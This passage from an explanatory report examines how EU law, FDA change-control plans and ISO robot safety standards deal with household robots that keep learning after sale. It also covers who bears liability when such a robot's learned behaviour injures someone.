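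The EU's AI Act uses a broader test for the systems it classes as high-risk. A change that the maker did not plan counts as a substantial modification, and requires a new assessment, if it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* exempts changes made by a system that keeps learning if the maker determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

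It is hard to decide what counts as a planned change. CERRE considers a company that periodically retrains its hiring software on the past year's applications, which may slightly alter how the software treats different groups. It is unclear whether this retraining requires a new assessment, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines. A maker can reduce the number of later assessments by describing its planned changes broadly at the start. For the household robot, the description "will learn new ways to carry objects" would cover almost anything, so an assessor should ask for testable limits, such as a maximum speed near people.

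The AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance after sale and to report serious incidents. In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, because the European Commission must add equivalent requirements, including monitoring and incident reporting, to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

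The household robot will therefore operate without them for its first year and several months of its second. The list of provisions to carry over also omits the AI Act's article on reassessing changed systems, so the Machinery Regulation's narrower definition seems likely to remain the test. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in other fields, such as recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027.

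### Advance approval of changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes, though it would cover the household robot only if the robot counted as a medical device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a maker can request approval of future updates when it applies to sell the device. In *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, Vecchione lists the plan's three parts as the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

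Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can introduce the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Some changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's guidance dates from 18 August 2025 and is not legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

This approach suits updates that engineers prepare and test before release, such as retraining a program that reads scans. It is harder to apply to a robot that learns something different in every home, because the maker would have to describe the limits of that learning without knowing what the robot will learn. Good evidence that such plans reduce harm to patients is also hard to find, and would require comparing injuries from devices with and without a plan.

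### Robot safety standards

Standards give makers more detailed requirements than laws do. The standard that most closely fits household robots is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its revised edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers robots for personal and commercial use and sets requirements for physical contact with people. In June 2026, this edition was a final draft awaiting approval to replace the 2014 edition.

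A separate ISO project, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), covers robots that have to balance, whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means, but only in industrial settings. BSI, the British standards body, said it was needed because existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't deal with the hazards of active balancing, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, and by June 2026 a committee was reviewing a draft.

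A humanoid in a kitchen therefore belongs under the service-robot standard, while the detailed work on balancing robots covers factories. Neither solves the problem of certifying a robot that learns. Nguyen and colleagues point out that robot safety standards assume a machine's behaviour is fixed when it is certified, and that they provide no clear way to recertify it as it changes.

### Who pays for what the robot learned?

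In December the robot knocks down a visitor while taking the short cut it learned in May, which runs behind the sofa. Nguyen and colleagues find it unclear whether responsibility for such harm should fall on the maker, the operator or the mechanism that produced the behaviour. The mechanism can't pay compensation, so in practice the choice is between the maker and the operator.

European law is more definite. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it was defective. A maker can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale if it came from software or updates under the maker's control. The visitor would therefore normally claim against the maker, even though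 the robot learned the habit in the family's living room.

The case is harder if the family taught the robot the shortcut or installed another company's skill. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can become liable in the maker's place. CERRE describes a similar rule in the AI Act, under which anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's duties. A court would then need to know which version was running, who had approved it and what the robot had detected before the collision. The court can order the maker to hand over the evidence it has, but the Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety decisions for only a year. If the visitor sues 14 months after the fall, the maker may already have deleted that data.
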